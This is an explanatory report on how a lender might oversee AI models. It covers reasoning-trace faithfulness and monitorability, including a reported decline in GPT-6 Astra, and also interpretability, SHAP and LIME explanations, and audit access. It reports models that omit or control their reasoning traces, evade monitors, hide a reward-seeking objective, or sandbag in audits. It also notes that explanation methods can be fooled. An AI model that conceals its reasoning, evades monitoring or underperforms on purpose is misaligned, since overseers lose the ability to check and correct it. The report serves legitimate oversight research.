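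The hint test may also be too strict. According to Exame, a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A trace that follows a hint without mentioning it is incomplete, but it still contains some of what determined the answer.

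High accuracy does not show that a model's reasoning trace is faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, inserts reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and checks whether the model's final answer follows it. A faithful model should then give the wrong answer. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.31, so the true correlation could easily be zero. A vendor that reports 97 per cent accuracy has therefore given the lender almost no information about whether the traces are faithful.

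A deployer that can see the traces can run a small hint test itself, without access to the model's weights. The lender could take 200 old files and run each one twice unchanged, to see how often the recommendation changes by chance. It would then add an irrelevant note to each file and run them again. Suppose 30 recommendations change, where chance would explain about four, and the note appears in six of the 30 traces. The note would then have caused about 26 of the changes but appeared in the traces for only roughly a quarter of them.

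### Measuring whether a monitor can catch problems

An overseer can use an incomplete trace if reading it helps her tell a bad run from a good one. This quality, called monitorability, does not always accompany faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up to the hint experiments, cites earlier work in which traces appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors. Monitorability also differed sharply between model families, so a result for one provider's model may not apply to another's.

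*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025), a study at OpenAI, directly measured how well a model's behavior can be monitored. One model performs a task, a second reads part of the record and answers a question about what the first did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. In some tests, they plant a hint and ask the second model whether the hint influenced the result. In others, they ask which steps the first model took, or whether its output has a property they can check, such as a cheat in code.

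The score is the product of two rates: the share of bad runs that the monitor flags and the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the bad runs and clears 90 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The score is therefore more informative than an override rate, which a reviewer can raise just by rejecting more cases.

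Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read only the trace did much better than those that read only the model's actions and final answers.

Other early results were also encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, scored traces on legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The leading models of the time scored highly on both. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about how to write their traces. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that cannot shape its trace on request probably cannot disguise it either.

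### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

That reassurance lasted about six months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer technical document, reports the tests behind this statement.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
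|---|---|
| Score of a monitor that reads only the trace | Lower at most trace lengths; the gap narrows for long traces |
| Score of a monitor that reads only actions and outputs | Higher |
| Score of a monitor that reads everything | Lower at most output lengths |
| Success at following instructions about the trace, for traces of similar length | 60.9% against 16.1% (GPT-5.5 Thinking: 1.7%) |

Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter traces and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, so a monitor has less to read. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, much of the gap closed in all but two of the tests. In those two, a planted change had shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave reasons that looked independent of it, as in the hint experiments.

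The better score for actions and outputs partly reflects a real improvement. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the cue that had influenced them. In other tests, OpenAI traced the difference to quirks of the test or to mistakes the monitor made about the older model. A monitor with the whole record still did worse overall, so this gain did not make up for the loss elsewhere.

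The last row concerns what OpenAI calls controllability. The test gives a model an ordinary question plus an instruction about its trace, such as avoiding certain words. A high score removes one reason to trust the trace, because overseers can no longer assume that the model is unable to change it when told to. It does not mean that the model hides anything in normal use.

Some of a model's reasoning can still be read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so if a task is hard enough to require a reasoning trace, the relevant reasoning should still appear there. This is the necessity argument from Korbak and colleagues, which still holds but now applies to fewer tasks.

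OpenAI also stresses that its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That is a fair caveat about evasion, but it does not apply to the short and empty traces, which appeared in ordinary tests where nobody had asked for them.

The company's main reason for releasing Astra anyway was that the model behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Better behaviour plausibly explains the lower count, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so part of the difference could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

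The decline also matters for compliance. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that being able to understand and observe a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes.

### Results from the last months of 2026

Later evidence suggests that Astra is not an exception. On 2 December 2026, AISI published its own tests of leading models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

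One of the study's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps, judged by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes.

A separate team reached a similar result with different tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every test task. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

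These numbers matter for routine work. A person needs a few minutes to compare a loan applicant's payslips with her stated income. A current model can probably do this check without writing down any reasoning, although times measured on competition maths don't translate exactly to paperwork. An empty reasoning trace would then be normal at the lender, and the reviewer would have only the output to examine.

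AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the study has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the decline extends beyond one company. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

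Reading the trace can make a monitor miss more violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the actions, and 51 per cent when also given the full trace. OpenAI has not explained why or stated how many records the comparison included. AISI says models from one family may share blind spots, and a plausible justification in the trace could also have misled the monitor. The result conflicts with the general pattern that Guan and colleagues found, so an organisation should test its monitor with and without traces before relying on either setup.

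*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines why models may become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can increase its control over the trace, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers expect this monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

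Korbak and colleagues had warned about developers who train on reasoning traces. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on Astra's traces. If that is right, a developer can avoid the best-known mistake and still lose much of its ability to see how a model reasons.

The role of architecture is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which sends text through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a word. The safety researchers it spoke to worried mainly that other companies might follow and take the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning. OpenAI is confident that architecture did not cause the jump in Astra's controllability, but this leaves open how much the design helps Astra work without leaving a trace.

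The study's two measures are proxies for monitorability. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors in some of the separate tests. The evidence for the direction of the trend is therefore stronger than the evidence for its consequences.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If traces are becoming less informative, overseers could look at the network's activity instead. Individual units are hard to interpret, but researchers can search for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a concept.

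In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that a band of middle layers in the company's model Claude contains a set of patterns for concepts that the model can put into words. They call this set the J-space. Reading it gives an overseer something like a list of the concepts active in the model at a given moment, including concepts that never appear in the text.

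Researchers could easily invent a label for a pattern, so they need to intervene on the pattern to show that it affects what the model does. Once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to produce the capital, the currency or the continent, which suggests that one representation is used for many tasks. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows what changes when the pattern is removed.

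The same experiment shows that most of what the model does bypasses the J-space, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). A credit model's bias against certain postcodes could arise in this automatic processing, where reading the J-space would not reveal it.

The result has had some outside scrutiny. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache had several rounds of exchanges with an Anthropic researcher, and the report changed partly in response to their queries. Their resulting commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discusses whether the finding resembles what theories of consciousness describe. They did not repeat the experiments or test whether the method helps anyone supervise a model.

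Assessments of practical oversight have so far been cautious. The Astra system card lists activation monitoring, which means checking a model's internal activity for warning signs while it runs, among the alternatives OpenAI is still investigating. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood". It also cites *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drawing on 25 expert interviews, which warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. Internal methods may also degrade, because further training can change how a network stores a concept, so a detector built for one version might fail on the next.

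An active concept also isn't necessarily the reason for a decision. Suppose a tool shows that "self-employed" was active while the model read an applicant's file. That is to be expected, since the file mentions it. To find out whether the concept caused the refusal, someone would have to suppress it in the model and see whether the recommendation changed. The lender cannot do this with a rented model unless it has white-box access or the provider runs the test for it.

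### Complexity, tools and disclosure

The evidence that growing complexity makes AI models harder to interpret supports only a specific claim, that the newest language models do more of their work without writing it down. Several groups have now measured this. A model's size is a poor guide to how much it leaves unwritten. Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model also needs more computing power to do this, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the larger, less readable one. Some of the loss in readability therefore depends on which model a deployer chooses to buy.

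Tools for reading a model's internal activity are improving, but they help different people from those who lose out as traces become less useful. Traces need no special expertise, so a deployer can use them whenever the provider shares them. Internal methods need white-box access and specialists, so for now they mostly serve developers and the few outsiders whom developers invite in.

Evidence that developers disclose less is mixed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had only two days of access to Astra with visible traces and no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces. OpenAI also asked AISI to temporarily process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, and Exame reports that AISI considers its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result.

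On the other hand, OpenAI itself published the bad news about Astra. In November 2026 it also signed agreements giving four outside assessors access to some internal resources. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. These examples come mostly from one company and do not establish a general trend.

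All of these measurements concern leading language models. A bank's ten-year-old statistical credit model is still as interpretable as it was when the bank built it. The premise that AI models are becoming harder to interpret applies to a bank to the extent that it moves work from such models to new language models, or that a provider updates a language model the bank already uses.

The second case is easy to overlook because the deployer does nothing. If the lender has access to traces, it can log the model version, the length of each trace and the share that are empty. If that share rose from 2 to 30 per cent in the month after an update, the lender's reviewers would lack a source of information in many more cases, even though its paperwork had not changed.

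## Checking that an explanation helps the overseer understand a decision

Front-line reviewers and customers rarely see a model's internal activity or full reasoning trace. They usually get an explanation of a single output, such as a chart beside a loan application or a sentence in a refusal letter. An organisation can attach an explanation to every decision and keep them all on file, but these records do not show whether the explanations describe the model accurately or help readers understand it better. An assessor needs to test accuracy and understanding separately.

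### Scores for each input's contribution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for splitting a payout among players who earned it together. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

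Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 65. With no information about an applicant, the model gives a baseline score of 50. For one applicant, it gives 60 from her income alone, 50 from her postcode alone, and 80 from both together, so the lender refuses her.

| Order in which the inputs join | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
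| Income, then postcode | 10 (from 50 to 60) | 20 (from 60 to 80) |
| Postcode, then income | 30 (from 50 to 80) | 0 (stays at 50) |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

SHAP therefore assigns 20 points to income and 10 to postcode, which add up to the 30-point difference between the baseline and the final score. The reviewer can't tell from these two numbers that the postcode affects the score only in combination with this income. If the model gives worse scores to low earners from certain districts than to low earners elsewhere, the reviewer won't see that pattern in the chart, although it is the one she most needs to notice.

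Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only method of this additive type that meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the credits add up to the model's output. The proof is about how to divide the score, so a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct division. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further, with examples in which SHAP credits inputs that are irrelevant to the prediction and gives no credit to inputs that matter.

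LIME, an older method, changes the applicant's details many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them, giving more weight to cases closer to the real one. If the four scores above are weighted equally, the formula again credits income with 20 and postcode with 10, but it predicts 75 for this applicant instead of 80. If each change from her real details halves a case's weight, the credits become about 23 and 13. Both calculations are correct, but they use different weights, which someone has to choose. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's choices are rules of thumb.

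The differences can be larger on real data. In a set of German loan records, LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods, according to *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025). *XALIGN* (2026) reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagree even on whether a value pushes a prediction up or down. Practitioners tend to settle such conflicts with ad hoc rules, according to earlier research cited in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). A lender that compares several explanations before choosing one could pick whichever is easiest to defend, so it should choose the method in advance.

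Both methods also test the model on artificial applicants. To remove the postcode from a calculation, the software typically fills in postcodes from other people's files, which can produce combinations that no real person has. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites a demonstration that an adversary can exploit this. A provider could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not artificial ones, and the charts would then look harmless.

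### Counterfactuals and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, for example "had your income been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published as the authors' own views, suggests that such explanations may suit consumers better than technical detail.

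Counterfactuals are easy to understand, but they can leave out a lot. The refused applicant would have scored 60 with an average postcode and 50 with an average income, so either change alone would have got her the loan. A letter giving only her income as the reason would be true, but she would have no reason to suspect that her address also counted against her.

Some lenders may prefer to have a language model turn contribution scores into prose. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for consumer loans and checked its explanation for one applicant, who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The scoring model put the probability of default at 94 per cent. The written explanation attributed this to the applicant's age, income and loan purpose, although the contribution scores showed that all three lowered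 the risk. It also omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

This is a single case with a small language model of 2.7 billion weights, so it gives no failure rate, and a larger model may do better. But it shows that careful instructions do not guarantee an accurate text, since the researchers had given the model only computed facts and told it to translate them. They recommend checking automatically, before anyone sees the text, that it names only supplied factors, gives each the right direction and includes the largest. If a text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. The check is easy to run, but it compares the text with the contribution scores rather than with the model being explained, so it cannot detect errors in the scores.

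### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the inputs that an explanation names and see whether the output changes as stated. A deployer needs only black-box access, a sample of past cases, and permission to run altered copies through the model.

The tester should write down what each explanation implies before running the altered case. A reviewer who reads that the postcode contributed 10 points would probably expect a score of 70 without it, which is still a refusal. Changing the postcode to an average one gives 60, which is an approval. The chart correctly showed that the postcode raised the score, but a reviewer relying on it would have predicted the wrong decision.

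There is no standard pass mark. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of universally accepted measures of correctness among the limits of current techniques, so the lender has to set its own threshold in advance. The threshold should depend on what the explanation claims:

- A counterfactual makes an exact claim that software can check, so every one should hold before a letter goes out. If 10 in a sample of 200 fail and the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, about 500 of them will receive a false statement.
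- A contribution chart should get the direction right in nearly every case. Changing the inputs it ranks highest should also move the output more than changing inputs picked at random.
- A written reason should pass the same test as the chart, run on the model itself.

Some inputs have to change together. Pratama and Tseng's data include both the applicant's income and the loan as a share of that income, so a tester who raises only one creates an impossible applicant. If the decision comes from a language model, the tester also needs to repeat some unchanged cases, as in the hint test.

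An explanation can pass this test and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a previous default ranked sixteenth out of seventeen inputs, apparently because the loan's internal grade already reflected it. A refusal letter that cites the grade would be faithful to the model. But the applicant would not learn that an old default had probably lowered her grade, so she could not object if the default had been recorded in error. The tester should also ask what goes into any input that is itself a score.

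### Testing whether an explanation is useful

An explanation is useful to an overseer if it helps her predict what the model will do. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the model's output on new cases, with and without explanations. For example, an overseer who can predict that the model will refuse most self-employed applicants can act on that knowledge.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the more careful tests of this kind, with 32 trained undergraduates and more than 2,100 responses. In one version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and made their predictions again. The new cases never included the explained examples, because an explanation can give away the answer. The researchers also balanced cases the model got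 right against cases it got wrong. Otherwise participants could score well by solving the task themselves and assuming the model agreed.

Hase and Bansal tried five methods on two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, and predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. One method, LIME, raised accuracy on the census task by 11.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points, from an average baseline of about 71 per cent. None of the other nine combinations of method and task showed a clear gain. If no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 13 per cent of the time, so the LIME result is encouraging but not conclusive.

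Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. One method that combined several kinds of explanation got some of the best ratings, but improved accuracy on the census task by only 0.33 points. A vendor's survey in which reviewers call the explanations clear therefore cannot replace the test.

Explanations from language models seem to raise people's confidence more than their understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. After they saw the model's explanation of its answer to a related question, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because a persuasive detail distracted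 them. The paper presents these results as evidence that explanations help, but a two-point gain is weak evidence. The rise in confidence is more worrying for oversight, because a confident reviewer has less reason to check the decision.

A lender can copy this design with its own reviewers. The explanation passes if:

- predictions improve by more than the margin of error compared with reviewers who get a second look at the same examples without explanations, since practice alone may help;
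- the improvement also appears in cases where the model was wrong;
- confidence does not rise much faster than accuracy.

The test needs a fair number of responses. Hase and Bansal's nine-point margin of error came from 179 responses, and cutting it to five points would take roughly 560. Fourteen reviewers could provide that many by judging 40 cases each.

Using a language model in place of a human reviewer would be cheaper, but it does not work well yet. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often predicted another model's outputs well without seeing any explanations or examples. On several datasets they scored above 70 per cent, where always giving the correct answer would have scored 50. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. A good score from a simulated reviewer therefore gives little information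 about the explanation, and none about whether the lender's staff would understand it.

### Explanations and over-reliance

A reviewer who can predict the model may still follow it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. Adding written explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it slightly more often will raise the overall rate, even if it doesn't help them catch mistakes.

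Other findings are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which text supporting the AI's answer increased over-reliance, because readers accepted plausible prose without checking its logic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that the AI was wrong. An analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported in Spatola's opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), may explain the difference. According to the analysis, explanations reduce over-reliance only under specific conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

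The lender's reviewer has 72 seconds per case, so a chart that takes two minutes to check against the file will not help her, however faithful it is. A note such as "declared income £45,000, payslip on page 3 shows £4,500" might help, because she can check it in a few seconds.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If explanations are this hard to get right, a lender could instead use a model that people can read directly, as Rudin (2018) argues organisations should in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched everything a complex model does could replace the model. Because the explanation is simpler than the model, it must be wrong somewhere, and a reader usually cannot tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

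Even close agreement can be misleading. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. The formula could predict the tool's outputs well and still be wrong about how it worked. (A tool can harm one racial group more than another without using race as an input, so her point is about the explanation and does not clear COMPAS of bias.)

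Complexity also causes data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate, and a judge could check it in her head. Like COMPAS, it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but a judge could see this at once and consider the charge separately.

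Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models necessarily make more mistakes, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan files. Much of the recent evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes an EBM's prediction as a sum of separate contributions, each of which a person can plot and inspect. Unlike the values in a SHAP chart, these contributions are the actual calculation. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, so it could show the joint effect of income and postcode separately. In *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of financial risk, an EBM's plot showed risk jumping once the gap between an invoice and the goods received passed a certain size, a threshold that an auditor could question directly.

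Studies usually measure the loss of accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Study | Interpretable model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), average over 40 datasets | EBM: 0.9188 | LightGBM: 0.9174 |
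| *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) | EBM: 0.8430 | CatBoost: 0.8439 |
| Pratama and Tseng, consumer loans | Logistic regression: 0.8663 | Combination of five models: 0.9539 |

The first two rows support Rudin. The EBM's small lead in the first row comes from 16 artificial datasets, and the reported averages imply that it was about 0.001 behind on the 24 real ones, but both differences are negligible.

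The loan data gave a different result. Out of 6,517 test applications, logistic regression missed 473 defaults and wrongly refused 570 good applicants, while the combined model missed 364 and wrongly refused 40. That difference matters to lenders and to the 530 additional good applicants refused. But Pratama and Tseng did not test an EBM, so their result shows the accuracy lost by using one simple model rather than by requiring interpretability. A lender that cites the accuracy trade-off should therefore say which interpretable models it tried on its own data.

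The objection about scope is stronger. All of these results come from tabular data, and an EBM cannot read a payslip or an applicant's letter. A lender can sometimes have a language model copy figures from the payslip and an interpretable model score them, so that the reviewer can check the figures against the document. This would not work for tasks such as judging an open-ended job interview, where the difficult part is interpreting the language.

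A readable formula does not guarantee that anyone understands it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once, and an EBM with dozens of plots far exceeds that limit. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy decisions that found interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. An EBM is its own explanation, so it needs no faithfulness test, but its reviewers should still take the usefulness test.

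### What bank supervisors accept

Few financial authorities have detailed rules on explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US (including a 2011 US text that regulators have since replaced). They found that only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability explicitly. Most of the others implied it through duties to document a model's logic and validate its design. Some of these duties, if read strictly, may be impossible to meet with a large neural network.

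The paper proposes a compromise in which requirements rise with the risk of the use. For critical decisions, supervisors could require an interpretable model or sufficiently informative explanation techniques, probably several at once. They could also require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones. A bank could get a waiver for a model that falls slightly short on explainability, but only if the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The bank would also have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring and automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme conditions.

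Pratama and Tseng's results show that the case for a complex model depends heavily on what it is compared with. A comparison with logistic regression would easily justify using their combined model, but it caught only six more defaults than a tuned random forest, which is also hard to interpret. A supervisor should therefore insist that the simpler model in the comparison be the best interpretable one available.

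Enhanced human oversight is another of the proposed safeguards, which makes the compromise partly circular. If a model is hard to explain, its overseers have less to work with, so adding more of them may not make up for the loss. The paper also proposes that banks record how they addressed explainability in their documentation and validation reports, but it does not propose testing whether reviewers can use the explanations. A bank could therefore meet that expectation with SHAP charts that its reviewers cannot use. Before granting a waiver, a supervisor could ask for the results of both tests, with the usefulness test run on the staff who will oversee the model.

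## Finding out what outside providers allow to be inspected

A lender that rents its model can run only the tests its provider permits. It can usually send in altered loan files and compare the outputs, which is enough to check whether an explanation is faithful. Finding out why the model does badly on self-employed applicants may require the training data, which the provider probably won't share. The lender also may not know whether the provider has changed the model since last month's tests.

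### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what an auditor can reach. Grey-box access reveals some internal information and falls between black-box and white-box access. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the provider built and deploys the system.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What she could learn about the lender's model |
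|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Which of the loan files she tries get a wrong answer |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Whether a refusal was a clear result or nearly a tie |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to train the model further | Whether suppressing the concept "self-employed" changes the recommendation |
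| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the provider's own test results and help from its staff | Whether the training data contained any self-employed borrowers |

Black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If an auditor runs 10,000 randomly chosen past applications through the model and finds no serious error, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for applicants who resemble the past ones. Casper and colleagues add that a provider who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. If the product includes a filter that blocks bad outputs, the auditor tests the model and the filter together, so she can't tell what the model would do if the filter failed.

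With white-box access, software can calculate which small change to an input would do most to push the model towards an error, which is much faster than guessing. Auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. They can look for evidence that a problem is absent, too. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. If she can't work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model probably isn't adapting to them, and this is stronger evidence than many sample conversations. The researchers acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

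Documents and data help an auditor decide where to look. If a provider trained its credit model only on salaried borrowers, a page of documentation could reveal this in minutes, while an auditor with only black-box access might need weeks of testing to suspect it.

Casper and colleagues mainly review earlier research and argue from it. Several of them worked for the evaluator Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access. Their case is plausible, but experiments in which auditors search for a known problem better show how much each kind of access helps.

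### Experiments with hidden objectives

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even where those graders were wrong, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

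The result fits the argument for deeper access, but it comes from a small experiment on one model. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the black-box team would still have had a one-in-four chance of being that team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

A later, much larger test produced different results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

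With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do use the model's internals, raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but did little for most others. One white-box tool, which tried to push the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent.

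Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. Human specialists might do better with the same tools. The agent never saw the training data, so these results don't contradict the 2025 experiment on whether that data helps.

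Black-box access varies in quality. The three best tools all needed more control than a normal chat window gives, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's reply. A lender that cannot get the model's weights could still ask its provider for these features.

Deeper access doesn't guarantee a successful audit either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed, even when they could examine the models' internal activity.

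An audit report is hard to interpret unless it states what access the auditors had. A finding of no hidden behaviour is weak evidence if the auditors had only two days and a chat interface.

### The limits a deployer meets

A company that rents a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which its software sends inputs and receives outputs, may face any of these limits:

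- It gets neither the weights nor the training data, so it can't trace a bias to its source.
- The provider hides the reasoning trace or supplies only a summary, which rules out a proper hint test.
- The provider updates the model without notice, so last month's test results may describe a model that no longer exists.
- The terms of service restrict testing. A ban on reverse engineering, for example, might be broad enough to cover thousands of slightly altered loan files.
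- The contract gives no right of audit, so the deployer has to rely on whatever certificates and summaries the provider offers.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitoring project that found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at seven providers. When the researchers asked about these changes, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

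Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A lender that runs such a model on its own computers can keep the same version for years. If it pays another company to run the model, it can no longer be sure that the version stays the same.

Financial firms report similar problems. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members of the consortium, which the Bank of England convenes, discussed in February how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. After engaging with around 140 firms in 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

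### Dependence on providers and what they disclose

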